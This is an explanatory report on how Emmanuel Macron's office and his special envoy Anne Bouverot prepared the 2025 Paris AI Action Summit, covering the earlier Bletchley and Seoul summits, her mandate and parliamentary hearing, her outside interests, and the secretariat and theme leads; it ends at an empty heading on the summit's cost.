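# How the French presidency and its special envoy organised the 2025 Paris AI summit

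## How did France come to host the summit, and why did the presidency run it?

The AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, took place at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and India co-chaired it, and representatives of more than 100 countries attended, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report on French AI policy by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court. The Paris summit was the third in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The next was in New Delhi in February 2026.

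President Emmanuel Macron's office, known as the Élysée, ran the preparations itself instead of leaving them to a ministry. It did so through a special envoy, someone the president appoints to carry out a specific task in the president's name. Macron gave the job to Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business executive, in March 2024.

### The summits before Paris

The first meeting, which the British government called the AI Safety Summit, dealt with "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day, and its possible dangers. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that such models could do serious and even catastrophic harm, by design or by accident. On the second day, according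 to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a number of countries and the leading developers agreed that states should have a part in testing new models before release, and participants backed a scientific report on frontier AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some participants suggested going further by turning voluntary commitments into law, presuming certain models dangerous until proved safe, and letting governments test models during training. The meeting left these ideas for the next summits, in Korea and France.

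Korea's meeting was planned as a "mini virtual summit" that would check progress on the Bletchley principles and feed into the French summit, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from the Washington think tank CSIS, but it grew into a two-day event. On 21 May 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired a virtual session of leaders, as Yang (2024) reported in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, and ministers concluded the summit the next day. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. Both texts placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety. The summit's deadlines mattered more to the French hosts. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments, and those without a published framework for measuring their models' risks were to publish one before the French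 summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ministers also wanted proposals in time for Paris on when a model's abilities become a severe risk, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human oversight. The next edition of Bengio's report was due by then.

So France took over a good deal of other people's unfinished work, but no staff to do it. The series had no permanent secretariat, no membership rules and no fixed way of choosing a host. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo published just before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called it an "improvised sequence of summits". They thought the looseness had helped at first, because governments join more readily when they aren't bound to a procedure and because each host could fit the event to its own interests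 and politics. But they warned that when a host sets the agenda with little outside input, the summit may get decisive results but risks serving only the host's national interests. In *One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

Each government therefore had to devise its own preparations. Sunak had used personal representatives to prepare an AI summit before France did, choosing the investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black. Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit* (2023) described their task as rallying leading countries and experts over three months.

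### The offer to host

The first official statement that France would host came on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley meeting, when Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced it in her opening remarks. Reuters covered the announcement in *South Korea and France to host next two AI Safety Summits*. A British government press release from the same day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), quoted a spokesperson for the French Presidency, who welcomed the process that Britain had started and wrote that France "will be happy to host the next in person Summit". The release put the French meeting a year away. Since it already included the French quotation, the two governments had presumably agreed on the plan before the Bletchley meeting began.

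Later French accounts are less precise about the order of events. Five days before the summit, Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that the president had decided to organise it more than a year earlier, following Bletchley (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), she connected the offer both with Bletchley and with a report on AI that she had just delivered to Macron. The report cannot have prompted the offer, because it reached Macron four months after Donelan's announcement, but it may well explain why he chose Bouverot. The official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* is the most misleading of the three, because it presents France's offer as a way to build on the momentum of the British and Korean summits, as if the offer had followed Seoul.

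France's plans to host predated the Seoul summit. It had offered in November 2023 and had an envoy in March 2024, two months before the leaders met in Seoul. At Bletchley, the British chair still expected Korea and France to hold further "AI Safety Summits", but in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. The French presidency may have drawn on the Korean meeting, but it had begun to redesign its own summit before that meeting took place. After Seoul, only the date changed, from the autumn of 2024 to February 2025.

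The promise to host the summit seems to have come from the French Presidency. Macron was not at Bletchley, and Heywood (2023), in a law firm's note, counted him among the notable absentees. Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, spoke there instead and urged the European Union to innovate before it regulated, the news site CSActu reported. Yet the British release attributed the French statement to the Presidency, and the Korean one to a spokesperson for the Korean government. A day later, when Britain published reactions to the plan for testing models, the French contribution appeared under the name of the French Government and dealt with technical programmes, including Confiance.ai (UK government, 2023). These labels are thin evidence, since a press officer may have picked either without much thought. But the Presidency label fits the press kit, where France makes its offer "at the initiative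 of its President".

### Who handles AI in the French state

France splits executive power between a president, whom voters elect directly, and a prime minister, whom the president appoints. The prime minister directs the government and answers to parliament. Both share responsibility for AI policy with many offices below them. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in steering or carrying out the national AI strategy from 2018 to 2022, and their roles were not always spelled out.

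The president sets the direction and makes the large announcements. In October 2021, Macron announced France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that pays for much of the strategy, and he announced the strategy's third phase at the time of the Paris summit. The prime minister controls more of the administration. The first national coordinator for AI worked within a service of the prime minister from February 2018 to November 2019. The prime minister must still approve any France 2030 investment above €15 million, a process that the auditors found takes several months. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and a directorate of the economy ministry jointly steer Inesia, the French institute that evaluates AI models and their safety.

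The national coordinator has been based in that directorate, the Direction générale des entreprises, since March 2020. The government moved the post there because so much of the strategy concerned industry and the spread of AI through the economy. The office is small, consisting mainly of the coordinator and one deputy. Political responsibility for AI moved more often. In September 2024, a member of the government had artificial intelligence in their title for the first time, as a secretary of state under the minister for higher education and research. Three months later, the post became a minister delegate position under the economy minister.

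The foreign ministry takes the lead abroad. French diplomats took an active part in the United Nations talks that produced the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that also covers AI. The ministry also has an ambassador for digital affairs, who represents France in international discussions on internet governance, online platforms and other digital questions. Henri Verdier held the post from 2018. On paper, the ambassador could plausibly have organised an intergovernmental meeting on AI. So could the economy ministry, because it had the coordinator and its minister had spoken at Bletchley.

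One reason for the Élysée to run the summit was its format. In the July 2024 interview, Bouverot described 11 February as a meeting of heads of state, with the previous day for companies, investors, researchers, artists and civil society. The French constitution has no rule about who organises such an event, but it gives the president the power to negotiate treaties and accredit ambassadors. French presidents have long treated diplomacy and defence as their own field, even though the government has the formal duty to conduct national policy. Heads of state come to Paris at the president's invitation. Diplomats call the official who prepares such a meeting for a leader a sherpa, which *The Future of the AI Summit Series* defines as the personal representative of a head of state or government. A minister's representative would be a step removed from the president while negotiating with counterparts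 who report directly to their own leaders.

This explains why Macron would chair the meeting and why somebody close to him had to negotiate its text, but not quite why the presidency ran the rest. France could have given its foreign ministry the kind of role it had at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Some 150 leaders came for the opening of that conference, but the foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, presided over the negotiations and his ministry did much of the preparation.

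The range of subjects probably counted against having a ministry or the coordinator run the summit. It had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. No single ministry covers all five, and a coordinator with one deputy was in no position to bring the labour, culture, economy and foreign ministries into line. An envoy backed by the president had a better chance. Political turnover later made the arrangement look wiser than anyone could have known in March 2024, as France had four prime ministers under the same president between the offer and the summit.

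The division of labour was clear at a parliamentary hearing just before the summit. On 5 February 2025 the foreign affairs committee heard Bouverot, the president's envoy, alongside a guest from Google and Julien Nocetti, who advised the foreign ministry's policy planning centre on digital matters. Only Bouverot spoke for the summit. Nocetti began by saying that he was giving his personal views, not the ministry's.

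### Macron's earlier part in AI policy and in summits

AI had been a presidential subject for seven years by then. In March 2018 Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and member of parliament for Macron's party, delivered a report on AI commissioned by Édouard Philippe, then prime minister. Within a day, Macron presented a national strategy based on it. The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, cost the state €1.3 billion and mainly funded research: four interdisciplinary institutes, research chairs and a public supercomputer called Jean Zay. The second phase, for 2023 to 2025, was meant to spread AI through the economy on a budget of €1.1 billion, a third less than the government had first announced.

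The auditors credit the strategy with keeping French research from falling behind, but find training, business adoption and the state's own use of AI badly neglected. One of their criticisms bears on the summit, because it shows that French AI policy was used to working towards scheduled political announcements. They trace part of the delay in the second phase to a habit of waiting for political confirmation at annual events such as the technology fair Vivatech. For the "AI Clusters", the strategy's largest programme, three years passed between the first announcement and the first commitment of money.

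France also began working with other countries on AI as early as 2018, when it and Canada started the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership supports responsible AI development and is now part of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies.

After ChatGPT was released, the government wanted to update the Villani report. In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up the AI Commission, an expert group chaired by Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion. Its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, went to Macron on 13 March 2024 with 25 recommendations. Much of the report concerned domestic policy. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that the commission had advised France to continue and expand funding for research and for the clusters that followed from the Villani report, and that the government was already acting on some of the proposals by July. But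 the commission also urged France to promote a worldwide system of AI governance, and France needed an agenda for its summit. As with the Villani report, a prime minister had commissioned the work and the president received it. Macron made Bouverot the summit envoy before the end of March.

Macron had used summits before. He convened the One Planet Summit on climate finance in December 2017, launched the Christchurch Call against terrorist content online with New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, in May 2019, and hosted a meeting on a new global financing pact in June 2023. The plan for the AI summit was much like these earlier events, where the president brought together other leaders, companies and campaigners outside the UN's formal negotiations and sought pledges from them rather than a treaty.

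Personal delegates had also prepared such meetings before, although no earlier case matches Bouverot's exactly. In 2012 President François Hollande made the environmental campaigner Nicolas Hulot special envoy for the protection of the planet. Hulot travelled widely to win support for COP21 but did not run it. In 2021 Macron asked the Cameroonian historian Achille Mbembe to prepare the Africa–France summit in Montpellier. Mbembe led debates in twelve African countries and shaped the summit's content, but he did not have the title of envoy, and Macron had invited no African heads of state. The closest parallel is Olivier Poivre d'Arvor, who served as the president's special envoy for the UN Ocean Conference in Nice, four months after the AI summit.

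## Who was the special envoy, and what was she asked to do?

### The offer and the appointment

Anne Bouverot was finishing the AI Commission's report in early 2024 when one of Macron's aides telephoned to offer her the post of special envoy, leading preparations for the summit. She thought about it and accepted. TIME reported this in February 2025, shortly before the summit, and described the post as unpaid.

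If TIME has the order of events right, the Élysée chose Bouverot before Macron received her report on 13 March, so the finished report can't have been the reason. The president's advisers probably knew roughly what was in it, though, and they had had about six months to see how she ran a commission.

Macron asked Bouverot to organise the next AI "safety summit", according to Modern Ghana's *France appoints engineer to lead artificial intelligence*, a repost of an article that the French broadcaster RFI ran on 29 March 2024. AFNU's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025), a guide from the French association for the United Nations, also puts the appointment in March. Neither gives the day of Macron's decision, so 29 March is best taken as the date of the news.

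### An engineer from the telephone business

Bouverot studied at the École normale supérieure, one of the most selective schools in France, and completed a doctorate in AI there in 1991. She didn't expect the technology to affect society any time soon, so she went into telecommunications. According to her World Economic Forum speaker biography, *Anne Bouverot*, she spent the first twenty years of her career at Orange, the French telephone operator. Her work there included business development in Kenya, Armenia, Tunisia and Portugal.

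In 2011 Bouverot became head of the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators. Its members compete, but they need common technical standards so that their customers can call people on other networks and use those networks when travelling. The association also runs the Mobile World Congress, a large annual trade event in Barcelona, and Bouverot had a leading part in organising it. She told TIME that the job was really telecommunications but "was also diplomacy".

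Her work at the GSMA was the closest thing in her career to the envoy's job. There she had to get companies and governments to agree without having authority over any of them, and she had to put on a very big event. The experience may also have shaped what she wanted from the summit. When the Washington AI Network's host asked her in July 2024 how voluntary safety promises could become real rules, Bouverot said the way forward was to set standards and publish how each company measured up to them, an approach a telecoms executive would naturally think of before a treaty.

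From 2015, Bouverot ran Morpho, a French company that sold facial recognition and other biometric systems to governments and businesses. It had 8,600 employees in 55 countries and annual revenue of about €2 billion. She left after its sale to a private equity firm in 2017, then founded the Fondation Abeona with Tanya Perelmuter to study how AI affects society. The foundation created a chair in AI and social justice at the ENS, first held by the researcher Kate Crawford, and helped launch an online course that more than 300,000 people have taken. Bouverot has chaired the ENS board since July 2022.

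Macron's envoy knew the technology and the companies, and she had dealt with governments for years, though always on behalf of industry. Her published biographies list no elected office or diplomatic post. For the Bletchley summit, Sunak had paired an investor with a former diplomat, whereas Macron chose one business executive and left the foreign ministry to supply the diplomats.

### The mandate on paper

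French presidents usually set out a task of this kind in a mission letter, which often includes a deadline, but they don't have to publish it. The Élysée does not appear to have published one for Bouverot, and neither the summit's press kit nor the record of her parliamentary hearing mentions a letter or a decree. There may still be a notice in the *Journal officiel*, the state's gazette.

The press quoted one phrase of the remit. In the RFI article, Macron asks Bouverot to continue international work towards "an open and democratic global governance of AI". The quotation marks suggest that the journalist copied the phrase from a written text, perhaps an Élysée announcement. Taken alone, it would make her job mainly diplomatic. It doesn't mention French industry, which later featured prominently in her own description of the summit, but one phrase may not represent the whole remit.

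At the hearing in February 2025, the Assemblée nationale listed her official title as special envoy of the president of the Republic "for the organisation of" the summit. The French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a press release of 29 November, gives it as special envoy of the president for the AI Action Summit. Both versions tie her to Macron and to a single event. The press often shortened the title to "special envoy for AI", which wrongly suggests that she ran French AI policy. France had a minister and a national coordinator for that.

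Her authority came from the president. Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, a biography from 2026, describes her as organising the summit "on behalf of the President of France". Some reports were unclear about this. Bloomberg's *Cellnex Says Oscar Fanjul Will Replace Anne Bouverot as Chair* (2024) attributed her appointment to "the French government" and described it as recent, although Macron had chosen her six months earlier. The distinction matters in France because a minister can sign decrees, direct civil servants and answer for a policy in parliament, while an envoy's title gives her none of these powers. She speaks for the president for as long as he wants her to, and other people's readiness to cooperate depends largely on their belief that she speaks for him.

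### What she did, and what others controlled

Without a mission letter, the best evidence of Bouverot's job is what she did and how she described it at the time. In July 2024 she told the Washington AI Network that she was in a "consultative phase". She had been in Germany the week before, had just met representatives of Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and other countries at the United Nations, and was about to meet the American government. She was also meeting trade unions to learn how they handled AI at work and whether other countries could copy any of it. She said France was not going to tell the world what to do about AI.

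On the same trips she met company heads, investors, academics and civil society leaders, and invited them to Paris. She asked the podcast's host for the names of women in AI she had not met, because she wanted the summit's photographs to show a better balance of men and women than such events usually do. By February, she told the deputies, more people wanted to come than the Grand Palais could hold.

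She also negotiated, hoping to "align on the main deliverables" (the texts and projects the summit would produce) with as many participants as possible. Much of this was ordinary diplomacy, but some was awkward. In mid-December 2024, she met at the foreign ministry with a South Korean official who was eager for his country to attend. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had declared martial law days earlier and parliament had impeached him, so nobody knew who would represent the country in Paris or whether its officials could come.

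The AI Action Summit's press kit adds a more formal duty. Bouverot and five thematic envoys, one for each of the summit's themes, were responsible for coordinating the working groups. Bouverot could ask a ministry for help, but according to the kit, the foreign ministry coordinated the contributions of the French ministries, and a separate secretariat organised the meeting and its communications.

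The largest project she promoted was a foundation for AI in the public interest, which became one of the summit's main announcements. It would pay for open datasets and software tools and for training in countries with little AI industry of their own. In the AFNU guide, Bouverot says she hopes to raise €2.5 billion over five years, including €500 million in the first year. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, spoke as if the foundation already had the €2.5 billion, but Bouverot was still raising money from others and had no such sum to allocate. She told TIME that partner governments would provide half of it, industry a quarter and philanthropists the remaining quarter.

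On 29 November 2024, Bouverot launched "Convergence IA", a set of challenges meant to show off French research and industry. She launched it with Clara Chappaz, then secretary of state for AI, and Bruno Bonnell, who was in charge of the France 2030 investment plan and whose office organised the challenges. Bouverot's name on the announcement connected the challenges to the summit, but it does not mean that she could spend France 2030 money.

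No public document shows that Bouverot had her own budget, and the summit's general secretariat handled its money. She also did not make the final political decisions. Macron had decided to hold the summit, co-chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and invited the other leaders to dinner at the Élysée on the first evening. Bouverot could prepare a declaration and find out who would accept which wording, but only governments could agree to it.

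These limits may have mattered less in practice than on paper. People return the calls of someone who speaks for a president, and an envoy who spends ten months talking to everyone involved will usually know more than the president about which agreements are possible. It remains unclear how much Bouverot settled alone and how much she had to take back to Macron or his diplomatic advisers. A published letter would have been most useful for clarifying this part of her mandate.

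### The hearing of 5 February 2025

Bouverot gave her fullest public account of the summit's aims at a round table held by the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee five days before the opening. The round table lasted about two hours and was open to the press.

She began by saying that the summit should make AI more concrete for the public by showing how people used it in health, industry, climate work and education, and should encourage more people to try it. She then described a "clear economic objective" to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The United States and China were ahead, and France would rely on its talent and on open source, meaning models and software that anyone can download and adapt. The organisers' diplomatic aim was to clarify who should lead internationally on different aspects of AI and to produce a final declaration that reflected a consensus on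 inclusive development. She announced two projects, the foundation and a coalition for sustainable AI that would measure the technology's environmental impact and promote more efficient models and hardware.

Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, asked Bouverot what concrete result she hoped for. Bouverot replied that the summit's purpose was too broad to reduce to one point, but that she hoped for either practical action or progress towards consensus on each subject. She said again that the goal was to position France and Europe on the map.

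That differs from the phrase about open and democratic governance in March 2024, and from her assurance in Washington that France was not going to lecture anybody. The audience explains part of the difference, since French deputies want to know what France will gain from hosting a summit. A host can also pursue both aims, but they conflict, because a convener needs participants to believe that she isn't there to sell them something. Andrea Miotti, who heads Control AI, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from the technology, told TIME that the event looked to him like an attempt at "a French industry fair". In the same article, Bouverot defended the broad programme by saying that no summit could solve everything and that she wanted to make the subject more concrete. This is a better answer to the complaint that Paris was trying to do too little about safety than to the complaint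 that it was promoting French companies, which she had more or less confirmed as an aim.

Several deputies pressed her on French sovereignty. Dominique Voynet, a Green, asked how Europe could develop AI without depending on the technology giants or damaging the environment. Bouverot proposed a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese ones, based on smaller open-source models for particular uses. These models also need less computing power and electricity. Christelle D'Intorni, from a right-wing group allied with the far right, asked whether France could attract anything like the $500 billion that American companies had just announced for the Stargate data centres. Bouverot gave no figure, but she thought France could make some of the investment alone and would have more effect by joining forces with the rest of Europe.

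A sharper exchange concerned Bloom, an open language model that the French research agency CNRS had supported. Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked what had become of it. Bouverot said it still existed. Chikirou objected that she had checked the day before and it didn't. Bouverot then explained that researchers could still find it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They may have been talking about different things, since Chikirou had originally asked about the project, and an open model can stay online for years after its makers have stopped developing it.

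Maud Petit, a centrist, asked what evidence Bouverot had for expecting AI to be good for employment overall. Bouverot cited work by Philippe Aghion, her co-chair on the AI Commission, which had found productivity gains at companies that invested early in AI. She expected some tasks to disappear, new jobs to appear and many existing jobs to change, and she stressed training. Her answer is reasonable, but higher productivity at early adopters does not show what will happen to the total number of jobs, since a company can gain at its competitors' expense or produce the same amount with fewer people.

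Michel Guiniot, of the far-right Rassemblement national, noted that a summit round table would discuss "efficient" governance and asked about the similarity to Elon Musk's new efficiency department in Washington. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the round-table titles well over two weeks earlier and not for political reasons.

The final exchange best showed the limits of her office. Chikirou asked what had happened to the AI Commission's 25 recommendations, given that the government was cutting the public research budget. She said the commission had wanted €5 billion invested over five years, but the RFI article reported that it had recommended €5 billion a year. When she got no reply, she asked again, and also asked whether Bouverot felt that anyone had listened to her. Bouverot answered that the report had helped to update the national strategy, that the state had already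 taken up some recommendations, and that she hoped to see others carried out at the summit and afterwards. As an envoy, she could not defend the cuts or promise money, as a minister might have.

Other questions got no answer. Fuchs had asked what future Bouverot saw for the series of summits and whether foreign governments wanted it to continue, but Bouverot's opening statement did not address either question. Jean-Louis Roumégas, another Green, asked what France or Europe had done to hold AI companies responsible for the poorly paid workers in Kenya, Madagascar and India who label their training data. None of the three speakers responded. No deputy asked Bouverot about the terms of her appointment, the cost of the summit or her work for companies.

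### Company roles and disclosure

When Macron appointed her, Bouverot was the non-executive chair of Cellnex, a listed Spanish company that owns telephone masts in twelve European countries, including France. A non-executive chair leads the board but doesn't manage the business. She had been an independent director for almost five years when Cellnex (2023) announced her election as chair on 27 March 2023. She stayed for her first six months as envoy and resigned on 1 October 2024 to focus on the task Macron had given her, according to Cellnex (2024).

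The envoy received no salary for her work on the summit, but she was paid as a director of Cellnex, a company that operates telecoms masts. Cellnex's *Annual Report on the Remuneration of Directors 2024* (2025) puts her pay from 1 January to 1 October 2024 at €244,000. If spread evenly over those nine months, a little over €160,000 of it falls after her appointment as envoy. The company's directors had also committed to putting 20% of their pay into Cellnex shares and keeping them until they left.

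Cellnex depends on telephone operators and on public decisions about infrastructure, and its chair was travelling the world for the president of a country where it does business. However, the company builds no AI models, and the summit was unlikely to decide anything about mobile masts. She ended the overlap by resigning as chair four months before the summit. Cellnex gave her workload as the reason, and there is no sign that anyone had complained of a conflict of interest.

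Her advisory work is harder to assess. The Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, a biography from the time of her mandate, says she "now advises a number of public and private technology companies and scale ups". The World Economic Forum's biography has the same sentence, so both organisations probably took it from a text that she or her office supplied. An adviser to technology companies who also helps to decide which companies appear at a summit has a more obvious potential conflict of interest than the chair of a mast operator. But neither biography names the companies or gives dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of her clients took part or whether the sentence was out of date.

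The Org's *Anne Bouverot*, an undated profile on a business directory, lists her as a current trustee of the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, which protects the editorial independence of the Reuters news agency. It also mentions work for the investment firm TowerBrook and a board seat at Ledger, a French maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency, both apparently in the past. These are only leads, because the directory isn't a company record, and the profile gives no dates to show whether the TowerBrook or Ledger role overlapped with the mandate.

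Her chairmanship of the ENS is public knowledge. The school contributed to the summit through its AI & Society Institute, which helped organise the public consultation beforehand, and by hosting an event on AI and democracy on 11 February. It has so many AI researchers that it would have been an obvious partner under any envoy.

French disclosure rules depend on a person's function, and unpaid posts are not exempt. The main text, a 2013 law on transparency in public life, requires anyone with a public service mission to prevent conflicts of interest or end them at once. An outside interest that only appears to influence the person's impartiality still counts as a conflict. If Bouverot's task was a public service mission, as seems likely, this duty applied to her from the start. The criminal code also forbids people with such a mission from holding a compromising interest in a business that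 they supervise, manage or pay as part of that mission. None of her known tasks gave her that kind of control over Cellnex.

A narrower group must also declare their interests and assets to the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique, which checks for conflicts of interest among public officials. The declaration of interests covers consulting work, board seats and shareholdings from the previous five years, so Bouverot's would have included Cellnex and any recent advisory clients. The law requires these declarations from ministers, members of their private offices, the president's staff and people whom the Council of Ministers appoints to senior posts, among others. It does not mention special envoys, so Bouverot's obligation depended on whether she legally belonged to the president's staff. The Paris Peace Forum and the World Economic Forum both placed her in the "Office of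 the President", but their descriptions do not establish her legal status. Even if she filed a declaration, the public could not have read it, because the authority publishes the interests of ministers and members of parliament but not those of the president's staff.

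## Who worked on the summit, and who paid for it?

Bouverot travelled, negotiated and spoke for the president, and she and the five theme leads dealt with the summit's content. The general secretariat, a temporary office with its own head, ran the event. It had to receive the national delegations and, according to the AI Action Summit press kit, more than a thousand people from companies and civil society.

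The two jobs must have overlapped. The Grand Palais had too few places, so the guest list was a political matter as well as a practical one, and it is unclear who made the final decisions about it.

### The general secretariat and its head

Chloé Goupille, the secretary general, is a career diplomat. She served in the French embassies in London and Berlin and advised the minister delegate for European affairs from 2013 to 2015, mainly on climate and energy, according to *Chloé Goupille*, a biography from the French chamber of commerce in Great Britain. She also worked in Washington for France's executive director at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. From 2020 to 2023, she was Macron's deputy Europe adviser and helped organise France's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2022, which involved many ministerial meetings and a leaders' meeting at Versailles.

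The job called for someone who knew how the French state receives foreign leaders and who had worked with the president's staff. Goupille also brought the diplomatic service experience that Bouverot lacked. Her biography mentions no earlier work on AI, but the job hardly required any.

The secretariat existed by 18 July 2024, when the economy ministry lent it an official, but it is harder to establish when and how France created it. French administrative orders begin by citing the texts they are based on. The order lending the official cites five, all concerning him, his department or a note from the minister. If a decree had created the secretariat, the order might have cited that too, though an order about one person's posting doesn't strictly need to. This is weak evidence, but the government may have set up the office by an internal decision that it never published.

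Most of the evidence suggests that the summit's administrative home was the foreign ministry. A French government press release gave journalists an email address for the secretariat on the ministry's domain, and the ministry posted news of the summit on its social media accounts. The budget is better evidence than the email address, since the ministry may only have been providing an email service. *Action extérieure de l'État*, the French government's official accounts of diplomatic spending in 2025, records the summit in the budget of the ministry's protocol department, which looks after visiting dignitaries and official conferences. However, the general presentation of the summit and the working groups' membership lists were on the Élysée's website.

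The size of the secretariat is unknown. The AI Action Summit press kit mentions "a dedicated team" that had worked for almost a year, but gives no number. The office did not close immediately after the summit. Goupille still had her title when she spoke at a conference in Denmark in May 2025, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Chloé Goupille*.

### How an economy ministry official joined the team

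The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024) assigned Vincent Divry to the summit's secretariat as its budget and financial adviser. Divry was a state administrator, one of the generalist senior officials of the French civil service. A month earlier, he had received a post in the Contrôle général économique et financier, a department of the economy ministry that monitors the finances of public bodies. The order cites a note from the minister dated 17 July. The head of the department signed the order for the minister the next day, and Divry started work for the summit on 22 July.

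French officials can move between employers in two ways, and Divry's case involved both. He held his post in the economy ministry under a *détachement*, in which an official temporarily leaves their original corps and the new employer pays them. He worked only part-time for the summit, under a *mise à disposition*, in which an official keeps their post and salary but works for somebody else.

A temporary office that borrows an official like this doesn't have to create a post or find the money for a salary, and the official has a job to return to afterwards. But a borrowed official's pay normally stays in the lending ministry's accounts, which makes it harder to work out what the summit cost. The order does not give the share of Divry's time that the summit would take, an end date or any terms for repaying the ministry.

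The loan of the official went through during a political crisis. Macron had accepted the resignation of Gabriel Attal's government on 16 July, the day before the minister's note. Bruno Le Maire was therefore a caretaker minister who could handle only current business, which evidently included lending an official. It would have been much harder that summer to get new legislation or large new funds for an office. The order still calls the event a summit on the "safety" (*sécurité*) of AI, although the leaders in Seoul had used its new name two months before.

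### Diplomats, ministries and the technology industry

Constance Mickiewicz negotiated the leaders' statement, the summit's main diplomatic text, according to her biography on the OECD's AI website. She had been a policy adviser for G7 and G20 summits. Before that, she worked for a development consultancy in London and, from 2018 to 2021, for the UN World Food Programme in Rome. Unlike Goupille, she does not seem to have come up through the diplomatic service.

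Bouverot, the envoy, found out what governments could accept, but Mickiewicz did at least a good part of the drafting, which takes many rounds for a statement that dozens of countries may sign. After the summit, Mickiewicz became special adviser to the president's AI envoy. The OECD lists her under the French Presidency but places her job at the foreign ministry. Both are probably right, since the envoy acted for the president and the ministry gave the staff office space.

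Ministries contributed far more people than the few named above. The foreign ministry's economic diplomacy directorate helped organise the summit. The economy ministry's Direction générale des entreprises ran "AI for Efficiency", a call for examples of organisations using AI successfully. It drew nearly 600 respondents, according to the Cour des comptes. The France 2030 office organised the 35 Convergence challenges. The ecology ministry hosted a side event on AI and the environment.

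Organisations outside the ministries did some of the work. The Paris Peace Forum, which holds an annual conference on international cooperation, ran a call for public-interest AI projects and selected about 50. Five organisations, including the French National Digital Council and the consultation platform Make.org, ran the public consultation. These bodies had their own staff, so a complete list of the secretariat's employees would leave out many of the people who prepared the summit.

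Goupille, Divry and Mickiewicz came from diplomacy, public finance and international organisations, which gives little support to the idea that people from technology companies staffed the summit. But they are only three members of a team of unknown size, and the secretariat may have borrowed others from companies or research institutes without announcing it. On the available evidence, the industry was better represented higher up, through Bouverot and some of the theme leads.

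The president's own advisers are the hardest participants to identify. The AI Action Summit press kit names none of them. Someone on Macron's staff presumably read the declaration before he did, a task his diplomatic advisers would normally have handled. The identities of the advisers involved, and how often they overruled the envoy's team, would be better evidence of the presidency's control of the summit than the secretariat's staff list.

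### The five theme leads

The AI Action Summit press kit called the theme leads "Summit Envoys", whereas Bouverot's title was special envoy of President Macron.

Henri Verdier, who was already France's ambassador for digital affairs, led the work on global governance. He had earlier been a technology entrepreneur and run the state's digital directorate. Choosing him gave the foreign ministry a direct role in the theme closest to its usual work. It also avoided having two people represent France in talks with foreign governments about AI governance.

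Guillaume Poupard led trust in AI, the theme that took over most of the safety work from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He had run ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, from 2014 to 2022, and then joined Docaposte, the digital subsidiary of the French post office. Cybersecurity was prominent in his theme. The summit programme also included a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would practise responding to attacks on AI systems.

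The organisers chose Roxanne Varza for the innovation and culture theme. She is the director of Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris owned by the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, and previously worked with start-ups at Microsoft. Her career fits the innovation half of the theme much better than the culture half, which dealt with copyright and how to pay artists and journalists. Station F also hosted the summit's Business Day on 11 February. It was an obvious venue, but the choice gave Varza's employer a prominent place in the programme.

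Sana de Courcelles led the future of work theme, which relied on talks between employers and unions. She was well prepared for this, having worked at the International Labour Organization, the UN agency where governments, employers and trade unions negotiate labour standards.

Martin Tisné led the summit's work on public interest AI. He heads the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative of the Omidyar Group, which manages the interests of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* described Tisné as "a key organiser" of the summit and as the founder of Current AI, the public-interest foundation that Macron launched there. He therefore helped decide what the summit would promote, and his own foundation was among the things it promoted. Nothing suggests that he did this for personal gain, and a new foundation needs someone who already knows the donors.

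It is unclear whether the five were paid for this work or declared their outside interests. The legal duty to prevent conflicts of interest probably covered Bouverot, and would have covered them for the same reason. Varza and Poupard worked in the technology industry, and Verdier had done so earlier. None of the five came from a company that builds the most capable AI models.

### What the event cost

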